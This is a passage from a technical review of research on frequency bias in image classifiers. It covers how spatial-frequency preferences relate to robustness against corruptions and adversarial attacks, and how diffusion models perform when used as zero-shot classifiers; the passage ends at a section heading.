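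Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and the low-pass filter all improve accuracy on high-frequency corruptions such as noise and blur, and reduce it on low-frequency ones such as fog and lower contrast. The filters give the most direct evidence, because they determine which frequencies reach the classifier. On ImageNet, the low-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog from 57 to 40 per cent and raised it on Gaussian noise from 45 to 49 per cent. The high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog to 65 per cent and lowered it on Gaussian noise to 40 per cent.

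The evidence from adversarial training is less clear, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained classifier scored lower than the ordinary one on low-contrast images, but this does not show a particular weakness to low contrast, since it kept 88 per cent of its clean accuracy and the ordinary classifier kept 85 per cent. On foggy images, however, it kept only 83 per cent, while the ordinary classifier kept 93 per cent.

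Whether adversarial training improves overall robustness to corruptions depends on the score. It raises average accuracy from 77 to 81 per cent, but worsens the other common score, mean corruption error (mCE), from 100 to 108. This score divides the error on each corruption by a reference classifier's error, here the ordinary classifier's, before averaging. The ordinary classifier makes few errors on fog, so each extra error there raises mCE more.

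AutoAugment beat the ordinary classifier on every corruption except pixelation, and its mCE was 64. A method can therefore avoid the trade-off, which appears when training or a filter pushes the classifier towards one end of the spectrum.

Frequency also fails to predict some results. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on images with random noise that had the same average spectrum as the fog corruption. The classifier's heat map showed better resistance to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent, probably because fog reduces an image's contrast in a structured way that random noise does not reproduce.

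*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) supports this explanation. Further training an ImageNet classifier on images with altered contrast improved its performance on fog, frost and brightness without reducing clean accuracy. Performance also improved on some kinds of noise but got worse on blur, so the effects did not divide neatly by frequency.

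### Changing the frequencies of the gradient

Data augmentation changes many things about a classifier besides its frequency sensitivity. In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) tried to change frequency sensitivity more directly, through the classifier's Jacobian. By "Jacobian" they mean the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which PGD also follows. This gradient has the same shape as an image, so it has a Fourier transform.

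Let M_1 to M_n be the magnitudes of the gradient's frequencies along one row of the transform, from lowest to highest. Chan and colleagues define the low-frequency bias of that row as

B = M_1^(α_1) · M_2^(α_2) · … · M_n^(α_n),

where the exponents fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. Strong low frequencies raise B and strong high frequencies lower it. They add up B over all rows and columns and train the classifier to increase the total while it learns to classify. Reversing the sign of this term pushes the classifier towards high frequencies instead, which gives a useful control.

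They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). With the regulariser alone, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack stayed below 0.2 per cent on all four datasets, no better than with ordinary training.

The definition of B suggests why. Its exponents add to zero, so doubling the whole gradient leaves B unchanged. The regulariser can therefore move the gradient's power to lower frequencies without making the gradient smaller. To first order, an attacker with an l2 limit of ε can raise the loss by ε times the length of the gradient, whichever frequencies the gradient contains, so a classifier with a large low-frequency gradient is open to low-frequency attacks. The l-infinity limit that Chan and colleagues used gives a similar formula, with the sum of the gradient's absolute values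 in place of its length.

Combining the regulariser with one-step adversarial training did help. This kind of training takes little compute but often fails, because the classifier can learn to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, one-step training alone gave 85 per cent accuracy under the one-step attack and almost zero under PGD. The table gives accuracy under PGD in per cent.

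| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One-step with the frequency regulariser | 19.6 | 46.3 | 23.4 | 18.9 |
| One-step with GradAlign | 46.6 | 47.0 | 23.9 | 17.8 |
| PGD adversarial | 56.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 also remained under AutoAttack, where the regularised classifier scored 43 per cent and the PGD-trained one 47 per cent. On SVHN, results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

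GradAlign is a regulariser that keeps the gradient similar at nearby points and has no frequency term. It does about as well as the frequency regulariser on three of the datasets and much better on SVHN. The frequency regulariser may therefore help mainly by preventing the failure of one-step training, and most of the robustness may come from the adversarial examples.

On common corruptions, the regulariser produced a trade-off similar to the one Yin and colleagues found. Adding it to one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 69 to 77 per cent and lowered accuracy on fog from 63 to 57 per cent. Reversing its sign did the opposite, giving 63 per cent on noise and 67 per cent on fog. The fog and noise results for one-step training vary by about four to seven points between runs, so the consistent direction of the effects is more convincing than any single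 difference.

The trade-off was much weaker without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the regulariser raised accuracy on fog from 59 to 62 per cent and on low contrast from 49 to 52 per cent, and accuracy improved on 17 of the 19 corruptions. Chan and colleagues note that these classifiers moved away from the highest frequencies without concentrating on the lowest ones. A stronger setting made the classifiers concentrate on the lowest frequencies, and overall performance got worse. A classifier can therefore move moderately away from the highest frequencies without becoming vulnerable to fog.

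### Combining classifiers with opposite biases

Saikia and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by averaging the predictions of two classifiers. The first resists high-frequency corruptions. They trained it with noise and blur, and smoothed the output of its first layer by penalising differences between neighbouring values. The second is the contrast-trained classifier, which resists low-frequency corruptions.

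On ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the corruption benchmark, the pair had an mCE of 47.9, against 51.9 for two ordinary members with the same basic training. Its error on clean images was also lower, at 22.7 against 24.0 per cent. On photographs of traffic, the error fell from 19.0 to 17.7 per cent in fog and from 13.5 to 10.6 per cent in snow.

This comparison does not isolate the benefit of opposite biases, because the pair trained on additional noise, blur and contrast changes. Saikia and colleagues ran a fairer test on 100 ImageNet classes, with mCE calculated as a plain average of error rates.

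| Pair of classifiers | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same basic training | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Both trained on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| One trained on noise and blur, the other on contrast | 11.4 | 28.4 |
| As above, with smoothing in the first classifier | 11.7 | 25.9 |

About 10 of the 13 points gained come from the additional training images, 0.6 from dividing the work between two specialists, and 2.5 from the smoothing penalty. The two specialists can have opposite biases, but most of the improvement comes from broader training, as it did with AutoAugment.

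### Attacks that use only low frequencies

Yin and colleagues also measured the spectra of PGD perturbations. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They look high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, which are concentrated at low frequencies. Against an adversarially trained classifier, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies too. These results give a reason to doubt several defences that blur or compress the input on the assumption that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. The heat map gives another, since it shows that ordinary classifiers are sensitive to nearly all frequencies.

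The spectrum of an unrestricted attack shows which frequencies the attack uses most, but other frequencies may work almost as well. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested this by building perturbations only from low-frequency cosine waves. For 224-pixel images, they kept the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, up to about 14 cycles per image. This left the attacker 2,352 adjustable numbers instead of 150,528. The attack still succeeded on every image, but its mean squared change was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack, which makes the typical change per pixel about 1.6 times as large. With 147 numbers, it succeeded on 56 per cent of the images.

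Low frequencies also help an attacker who can see only the classifier's answers and must search by trying random changes. Guo and colleagues found that random low-frequency changes fool a classifier more often than random changes of the same size to all pixels. Restricting one standard attack to low frequencies cut the number of queries to about a quarter. The perturbations also got past defences based on JPEG compression and on reducing the number of brightness levels.

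Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks succeed because of the frequencies they use or only because they search a smaller space. They restricted attacks to the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, and the low-frequency attacks were the most successful. Their targets included the four best defences from a 2017 ImageNet competition. Each combined adversarially trained classifiers with a step that cleaned or transformed the input, and the winner used a trained denoiser. Against low-frequency attacks, that denoiser added no protection to the classifier behind it, and the defended classifiers were roughly as vulnerable as an undefended one.

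This result has two caveats. The low-frequency perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of 16/255, although people could still recognise the objects. Unrestricted attacks also worked better than low-frequency ones against undefended classifiers, so the weakness to low frequencies was specific to these defences.

On CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues found no such gap. Against an adversarially trained classifier, an unrestricted attack succeeded on 55 per cent of images, while an attack restricted to the lowest quarter of frequencies in each direction succeeded on 37 per cent. They attribute the difference between datasets to CIFAR-10's small images, which contain few frequencies. A defence tested only on CIFAR-10 could therefore have a low-frequency weakness that appears only on larger images.

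### Weak bands differ between datasets

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that the frequencies at which classifiers are most vulnerable depend on the dataset, so adversarial perturbations are not inherently high- or low-frequency. They confined attacks to one frequency at a time. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers were most vulnerable at high frequencies, and adversarial training reversed this pattern. Ordinary TinyImageNet and ImageNet classifiers were more vulnerable at lower frequencies. Adversarial training made them more robust across the whole spectrum, but they remained more vulnerable at lower frequencies.

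Maiya and colleagues also trained classifiers with 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed at random. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet, so larger images seem to make classifiers depend more on that quarter. But they measured frequency relative to the pixel grid, so the lowest quarter extends to about seven times as many cycles per image on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. They report similar patterns at other image sizes, which suggests that size is not the whole explanation.

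Their ImageNet result also qualifies the finding of Sharma and colleagues. The competition defences used an early form of adversarial training, with perturbations made for other classifiers. Maiya and colleagues attacked the classifier itself during training, and tested with a perturbation limit of 4/255 instead of 16/255. Under those conditions, adversarial training did protect ImageNet classifiers at low frequencies.

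In another experiment, they restricted the attacks used in adversarial training to chosen frequencies. Each classifier resisted attacks at the frequencies it had trained on. Training on middle or high frequencies also protected against attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while training on low frequencies protected against fewer.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports a similar dependence on the data, with TinyImageNet classifiers much more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. It also reports that when a classifier takes more information from low frequencies, the perturbations that fool it shift to low frequencies too. This is a problem for the idea that coarse structure protects a classifier, because an attacker can target whichever frequencies the classifier uses.

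### Channel width, shape bias and robustness

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured how wide a range of frequencies classifiers depend on, rather than whether they prefer low or high ones. They showed 14 people and 76 neural networks grey, low-contrast ImageNet pictures with noise in one frequency band at a time. Each band was one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. For each band, they found the amount of noise that reduced accuracy to 50 per cent. They use the term "channel" for the bands where little noise was enough to do this to an observer, whether a person or a network.

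The human channel was one octave wide, at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. So people do not rely mainly on the lowest frequencies, at least in this task, and copying human vision would not mean blurring the input as much as possible. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise at frequencies that hardly disturb people could still disturb the networks.

Three properties of the channel (its width, its centre and its peak sensitivity to noise) together explained 51 per cent of the variation in shape bias between networks. Networks with narrower channels had more shape bias. Adversarial robustness showed no such pattern across all 76 networks. Among the adversarially trained networks, the same properties explained 66 per cent of the variation in robustness, but the more robust networks unexpectedly had wider channels.

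The 66 per cent figure is weak evidence because it comes from only ten versions of one architecture, ResNet-50, trained with increasingly strong attacks. With ten networks, three random measurements would explain about a third of the variation by chance. Stronger adversarial training could also change both the channel and the robustness without one causing the other. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrower channels might make networks more robust, but they did not test this, and among the adversarially trained networks, greater robustness went with wider channels.

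The test may also exaggerate the widening. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper point out that adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images even without noise. These networks start closer to the 50 per cent threshold, so less noise in any band takes them below it. Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this in their own version of the test by dividing by the accuracy on noise-free, low-contrast images.

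They applied this test to 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, and also measured each network's shape bias and its low- and high-frequency bias. They calculated frequency bias by dividing accuracy on low-pass or high-pass images by accuracy on unfiltered ones. Because all the networks shared an architecture, differences in architecture could not explain the results, as they could have in earlier comparisons. Many of the correlations reported in those comparisons disappeared.

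None of the biases predicted performance on all the tests, which used ordinary images, corrupted images, sketches and other unusual renderings, and PGD attacks. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest, so a correlation found in one group could vanish or reverse in the other. Robustness to PGD was unrelated to performance on most of the other tests.

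Gavrikov and Keuper's clearest positive result was that networks with a stronger high-frequency bias tended to generalise better. A network scores high on this measure if it can still recognise objects from fine detail alone, and it may use coarse structure just as well. The result therefore fits the success of AutoAugment, which made classifiers more robust without making them ignore fine detail. It does not support the idea that a classifier should discard high frequencies to generalise.

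### Imposing a frequency preference during training

The most recent controlled test comes from research on brain-like networks. Networks trained to imitate activity in the visual cortex resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed that this is partly because they inherit a preference for low frequencies. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that robust networks have preferred frequencies closer to those of the primary visual cortex than non-robust networks do. Neither finding shows whether the frequency preference causes the robustness.

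Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, first examined how robustness correlated with frequency reliance in networks trained to match human brain scans from seven areas along the visual pathway, and in several controls. They used the spectrum of successful PGD perturbations to measure which frequencies each network relied on. Robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on the human channel (28 to 56 cycles), 0.87 with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles, and −0.81 with reliance on the highest octave (56 to 112 cycles).

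For each frequency band, they then trained new networks to rely more on that band. They scrambled the phases outside the chosen band in 30 or 50 per cent of the training images, so a network could learn to classify those images only from the intact band. Spectra of attacks on the new networks confirmed that the networks relied more on the intended band.

| Frequencies left intact | Adversarial robustness compared with ordinary training |
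|---|---|
| Human channel (28 to 56 cycles) | Lower, and lower still with more scrambled images |
| Below 3.5 cycles, or wider low-frequency ranges | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |

The correlation of 0.98 thus did not predict the effect of changing the preference. Brain-guided networks that relied more on the human channel were more robust, but imposing that reliance made networks less robust. Imposing a reliance on low frequencies improved robustness only modestly, even though the imposed shift was much larger than the one in the brain-guided networks. If low-frequency reliance were the main cause of the brain-guided networks' robustness, the larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain.

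Shao and colleagues also did the reverse, scrambling a single band and leaving the rest of the image intact. Robustness fell when they scrambled the human channel and fell further when they scrambled the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Coarse structure therefore contributes to robustness, although a stronger preference for it adds little. Training on filtered images, the more common way to create a low-frequency bias, gave no advantage.

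The 2026 results show that low-frequency preference is only a small contributing cause of robustness, a lesser role than Li and colleagues proposed. This is consistent with the earlier failure of Chan and colleagues' regulariser when used alone, although the two methods are very different. Even if a classifier does inherit a low-frequency preference from a diffusion model, that preference alone is unlikely to produce a large gain in robust accuracy.

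Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness depends less on a network's frequency preference than on how it arranges its internal representations, with images of the same category close together and easy to separate from others. A frequency preference could then be a by-product, because coarse structure tends to stay the same when an object moves or turns. Their frequency-biased networks were barely more similar to the brain than ordinary ones, which fits this view but does not establish it. The experiment also does not rule out a benefit from a mix of preferences, because it imposed one preference on the whole network, whereas neurons in the visual cortex prefer many different frequencies.

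## Tests of diffusion models used as classifiers

The most direct test of the low-frequency explanation is to use a diffusion model itself as the classifier. The same denoiser then generates images and assigns labels, so the bias does not have to pass from one network to another.

### Classifying by denoising

Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, turned Imagen and Stable Diffusion into classifiers without further training. By Bayes' rule, if all labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label for an image is the one that gives the image the highest probability. They estimated that probability from a weighted average of the model's denoising errors, because a diffusion model cannot compute it directly.

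The classifier draws a step t between 0 (clean) and 1 (pure noise) and adds the corresponding noise to the image. It then runs the denoiser once for each label, with a prompt such as "a photo of a cat". If the noise hides most of the animal, the prompt "cat" makes the denoiser fill in a cat and the prompt "dog" makes it fill in a dog. The classifier measures the squared distance from each estimate to the original image, multiplies it by a weight w_t that depends on the step, and repeats the process with new steps and new noise. It returns the label with the smallest average:

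label = argmin over k of E[w_t · ‖x − D(x_t, t, y_k)‖²].

An ordinary classifier scores all labels in one run, whereas the denoiser handles one label at a time. With K labels and N noisy copies of the image, a diffusion classifier therefore needs K · N runs. Clark and Jaini reduced N about a hundredfold by testing every label on the same noisy copies, so that only the label could cause a difference in error. Dropping labels with clearly higher errors reduced the computation by another factor of eight to ten. The classifier still needed tens of runs per label on average, or tens of thousands for one image with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Huang and colleagues cite this amount of computation as an obstacle to full evaluations on ImageNet.

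Imagen has a base model that produces 64-pixel images and two models that enlarge them. Only the base model classified well. The first enlarging model reached 16.1 per cent on ImageNet, because it receives the small image as a guide and the prompt hardly affects what it adds. Imagen's results as a classifier therefore come from 64-pixel images, which can represent at most 32 cycles across their width.

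### Shape bias and blurred images

Jaini and colleagues, who suggested that denoising favours global shape, tested the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and the non-diffusion text-to-image model Parti, on 17 sets of distorted images. Five sets each changed the images in one way, for example into sketches, silhouettes or pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The other twelve applied distortions such as blur and noise at increasing strengths. They compared the results with those of 52 discriminative models (ordinary classifiers trained to predict labels) and several larger models, and with 85,120 judgements by 90 people.

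Imagen had a shape bias of 99 per cent and Stable Diffusion 93 per cent, compared with an average of 96 per cent for the human observers and 21 per cent for a standard ResNet-50. Shape bias counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture. In Clark and Jaini's earlier test on the same kind of images, Imagen named the correct shape 84.4 per cent of the time, so most of its errors must have been labels that matched neither.

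Over all 17 sets, Imagen had an accuracy of 0.71 and Stable Diffusion 0.69. Both were close to human accuracy but below the 0.80 reached by ViT-22B, a very large discriminative model with a shape bias of 87 per cent.

Jaini and colleagues proposed their low-frequency explanation after noticing that Imagen's reconstructions usually lacked texture. As the explanation predicts, Imagen did as well as people on blurred images but much worse than people on high-pass images. Across 60 models, accuracy on blurred images correlated with shape bias at .59, which accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in shape bias.

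Stable Diffusion fits the explanation less well. It classified high-pass images more accurately than Imagen but still had a shape bias of 93 per cent. A model can therefore have a strong shape bias without being poor at recognising objects from fine detail.

### A ResNet-50 trained with diffusion noise

To test one possible cause, Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with diffusion-style noise added to the images. The network was trained only to classify, so the experiment separates the effect of training on noisy images from the effect of learning to denoise them.

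| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy over the 17 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 0.56 |
| Noise in training only | 57% | 0.57 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 |

Jaini and colleagues emphasise the rise from 21 to 78 per cent, but 21 of those 57 points appear only when the test images are noisy too. The noise was heavy, with a median level of 1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Their code draws a number u between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by √u and adds noise of standard deviation √(1 − u), which gives a noise level of √((1 − u)/u). In the example spectrum of 100/f², whose contrast is similar to a photograph's on this scale, noise at the median level exceeds the signal at all frequencies above 10 cycles. Half of the noisy images would therefore have had little usable texture left. Without usable texture, a network will rarely assign the texture label, and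 the fall in accuracy from 0.56 to 0.43 suggests that the noise also removed much of the other information needed for classification.

The row with noise in training only is better evidence of a lasting change in the network, because the network was tested without noise and still classified by texture less often. This agrees with the heat maps of Yin and colleagues, in which training with Gaussian noise reduced sensitivity to high frequencies. But accuracy hardly changed (0.57 against 0.56), so the 36-point increase in shape bias came with almost no gain in general robustness. The noise-trained network also trained for 300 epochs instead of 90, which may account for some of the difference.

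The experiment supports a link between noise and shape bias, but it does not show that generation order causes shape bias, since a ResNet-50 has no generation order. The ResNet-50's shape bias of 57 per cent is also well below the 93 to 99 per cent of the diffusion classifiers.

### High shape bias without denoising

Parti has a shape bias of 92 per cent, almost the same as Stable Diffusion's, but it does not add or remove noise. It converts an image into a sequence of tokens and predicts them one after another, so it can compute the probability of an image under a given label exactly, without averaging over noise levels. Denoising is therefore not necessary for a human-like shape bias. It might still contribute to the robustness of the other two models, since Parti's accuracy over the 17 sets was only 0.58, but Parti also differs from them in its training data and architecture.

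Parti, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all learned from very large collections of captioned images and classify by scoring how well an image fits a caption. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions but does not generate images, had a shape bias of 80 per cent when Jaini and colleagues gave it one prompt per class. With 80 prompts per class, its shape bias fell to 57 per cent while its accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.71. Both tests used the same image encoder, so its sensitivity to each frequency did not change. The wording of the labels alone can therefore change shape bias by more than 20 points.

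Generative training is another possible explanation for the shape bias. Jaini and colleagues found that CapPa, which is trained to caption images and does not learn by denoising, was more shape-biased than most discriminative models but less so than the three image generators. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) examines joint energy-based models, which also learn without denoising. These models learn both to classify images and to model their distribution, and their shape bias varied with the balance between the two goals. Adjusting the test images to raise their probability strengthened the shape bias at some settings and moved the images towards texture at others.

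### Noise levels and high-pass images

Jaini and colleagues suggest that Imagen may have difficulty with high-pass images because the weighting w_t = exp(−7t), which halves with every increase of 0.1 in t, favors low noise levels. The theory of the best denoiser suggests the opposite, since the denoiser has to recover fine detail at low noise levels.

A calculation for Gaussian data makes this precise. Suppose that each class k has its own mean m_k along one covariance mode and that all classes share the variance λ. Given the noisy value y, the best denoiser for label k returns w·y + (1 − w)·m_k, where w = λ/(λ + σ²) is the Wiener factor. For an image whose true value is c, its expected squared error is

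(1 − w)²(c − m_k)² + w²σ².

Only the part before the plus sign depends on the label. The factor (1 − w)² therefore determines how much a difference between classes at that frequency counts at each noise level. The table gives this factor for the example spectrum.

| Noise level σ | f = 1 (λ = 100) | f = 10 (λ = 1) | f = 50 (λ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
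| 0.2 | 0.0000002 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

At σ = 0.2, the layout is visible in the noisy image, so the label cannot improve the denoiser's estimate of it, and nearly all the evidence for the label comes from fine detail. At σ = 10, the label affects the estimate at every frequency, but low frequencies usually provide the most evidence because images differ most there. Giving more weight to low noise levels should therefore help classify high-pass images.

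The weighting could still explain Imagen's poor performance on high-pass images, because exp(−7t) puts less weight than the usual training losses on the low noise levels at which fine detail counts. Clark and Jaini compared it with two standard weightings, the signal-to-noise ratio and its derivative, which both put more weight on low noise. They chose the exponential because it resembled weights they had fitted to maximise accuracy on CIFAR-100. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, Imagen scored 68.9 per cent with a near-identical exponential weighting and 56.1 and 62.0 per cent with the standard ones. They attribute this difference to Imagen's poor classification at very small noise levels. If so, putting more weight on those levels might not improve its performance on high-pass images.

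A simpler explanation is resolution. Shrinking a high-pass image to 64 pixels removes much of its remaining detail, which may leave Imagen little information for classifying it. Stable Diffusion received 512-pixel images and Parti 256-pixel ones, and both did better. Researchers could separate the two explanations by scoring Imagen on the same high-pass images with several weightings and by testing an ordinary classifier on 64-pixel versions.

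The likelihood bound weights each noise level by the derivative of the signal-to-noise ratio. In the Gaussian model, adding up (1 − w)² over all noise levels with this weighting gives exactly 1/λ, so each mode contributes (c − m_k)²/λ to the comparison. This measures differences relative to the variation within a class, so a fine wave counts as much as a coarse one if it separates the classes equally well. For Gaussian data, a diffusion classifier therefore has no low-frequency bias, even though its denoiser generates coarse structure first. A bias could come from a weighting that puts less emphasis on low noise levels, from the network's errors, or from features of photographs that the Gaussian model leaves out.

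The choice of weighting can greatly affect results. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on matching images with captions. The newest, SD3-m, was the best at generating complex scenes but scored lower than the older versions on real images (39 against 43 per cent). It was also particularly sensitive to the choice of steps. Weights fitted on 5 per cent of a target dataset removed much of this gap, and they helped most when the images looked unlike the model's own output. A frequency preference measured in one diffusion classifier may therefore come from its weighting as much as from its denoiser.

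### Adversarial attacks

Shape bias and accuracy on distorted images do not show whether a classifier resists adversarial attacks. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked diffusion classifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. They also tested a version that first applies likelihood maximisation, which changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 to lower the denoising error computed without a label. This makes the image more typical under the model. They call the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the attacks use AutoAttack's update rules.

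| Classifier | Clean | l-infinity 8/255 | l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 |
| Likelihood step, then ordinary classifier | 87.9 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Likelihood step, then diffusion classifier | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Adversarial training for l-infinity, with generated images | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 |
| Adversarial training for l2, with generated images | 95.9 | 53.3 | 84.8 |
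| Joint energy-based model | 92.9 | 8.2 | 26.4 |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The plain diffusion classifier is far more robust than ordinary classifiers without adversarial training, whose accuracy under such attacks is close to zero. But under the l-infinity limit, its robust accuracy is only about half that of the adversarially trained network. Most of the headline figure of 75.7 per cent comes from the preliminary step, since an ordinary classifier with the same step reaches 71.7 per cent.

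That step also makes the evaluation harder. Its exact gradient needs so much memory that Chen and colleagues could compute it only for a version with one adjustment instead of five. For the full version, they approximated the gradient by treating the step as if it left the image unchanged. With one adjustment, attacks using the exact gradient lowered robust accuracy to 69.5 per cent and those using the approximation lowered it to 69.9, so the approximation seems adequate there, though it may not be with five. Chen and colleagues attacked the plain classifier directly, so its 35.9 per cent is the more reliable result.

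They also tried StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. It reduced the adversarially trained networks' accuracy to 5 per cent or less but did not make the plain diffusion classifier misclassify any additional images. Such a complete failure can mean either that the classifier is highly robust or that the attack does not suit it.

The last row of the table is relevant to the frequency explanation, although Chen and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. The score-based classifier also relies on a model trained to remove noise, but it computes an image's probability by integrating along the path from image to noise. Its robust accuracy was zero. Ordinary score-based models also generate coarse structure first, so generation order cannot be sufficient for robustness. The way a classifier uses the model to reach a decision must matter too.

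Chen and colleagues themselves attribute the robustness to accurate modelling of the data. They derived the best possible denoiser for a finite set of images and found that a classifier built from it had 100 per cent robust accuracy. This classifier compares the input with the stored images of each class and favours the class with the closest ones. However, the stored images included the test images, so an attacked picture could still match its own original. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of robustness on new images. The classifier measures closeness by squared pixel distance, which weights changes of a given size equally at every frequency, so it does not need a low-frequency bias to be robust.

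Chen and colleagues neither measured which frequencies the successful attacks used nor restricted the attacks to chosen bands. Attacks confined to one frequency at a time, like those of Maiya and colleagues, would show whether a diffusion classifier is especially resistant to high-frequency perturbations.

### Certified robustness

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given distance changes a classifier's prediction, which a failed attack cannot prove. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) derives such certificates for diffusion classifiers. It first bounds how quickly the plain classifier's output can change as the image changes. This bound does not depend on the number of pixels, but it certifies an average l2 radius of only 0.156 and can never certify more than 0.39.

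Randomised smoothing gave larger radii. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, no perturbation smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the result, where σ is the strength of the added noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

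Ordinary diffusion classifiers are designed for clean images, so Chen and colleagues derived versions that classify noisy ones. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the best version had certified accuracy of 82.2 per cent at a radius of 0.25, 70.7 per cent at 0.5 and 54.5 per cent at 0.75. The previous best method was 4 to 6 points lower, despite using extra training images. On 64-pixel ImageNet images, certified accuracy at the same radii was 46.3, 38.3 and 35.2 per cent.

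The certificates do not cover the l-infinity attack of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 1.74, well beyond the largest radius in these tests. The certificates also require a great deal of computation. The best setting used 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, or 100 million denoiser evaluations for one image. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by quickly narrowing down the candidate classes.

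The guarantee comes from averaging over noise and holds for perturbations at any frequency. It applies to any classifier that remains accurate on noisy images. Denoisers have an advantage here because they train on such images. Heavy noise also forces a classifier to use coarse structure, but the experiments do not separate this effect from the benefit of a more accurate model.

### Shortcuts in the training data

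A classifier can fail even without an attacker if it learns a shortcut, such as recognising a water bird by the water behind it, and then sees a water bird on land. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five benchmarks with shortcuts or unfamiliar test data. They trained all models from scratch, so none had the advantage of the huge image collections used to train Imagen and Stable Diffusion. They note that earlier shape-bias results might be due to that extra data or to a resilience specific to diffusion.

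The generative classifiers did better on all five benchmarks. On the hardest group of Waterbirds images, in which the bird does not match its background, the diffusion classifier was 79.4 per cent accurate and a standard discriminative classifier was 32.2 per cent accurate. On microscope images from a hospital that contributed no training data, they were 90.8 and 78.3 per cent accurate. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 only 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds.

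On one of the benchmarks, which consists of online comments instead of images, using an autoregressive text model as a generative classifier raised accuracy on the hardest group from 53.3 to 61.4 per cent but lowered overall accuracy from 90.6 to 79.8 per cent. Text has no spatial frequencies and this model does not remove noise, so at least this gain must have an explanation other than the low-frequency bias of diffusion models.

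Li and colleagues propose that a discriminative classifier stops learning once a shortcut explains most of its training examples, because its loss is then low. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, so it continues to learn from the other features. Measurements on the text models support this, as the training signal from typical examples soon vanished in the discriminative model but persisted in the generative one. Adding a generative objective to the discriminative model did not help (35.4 against 35.7 per cent on the hardest group, compared with 61.4 for the generative classifier with the same architecture).

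They also studied linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that models each class as a Gaussian. It gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, and it lost its advantage over a discriminative method when they made the useful feature more variable. Dividing by λ in the likelihood-weighted diffusion classifier applies the same rule. The features that vary least may be coarse outlines in one dataset and fine markings in another.

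### Errors that depend on area

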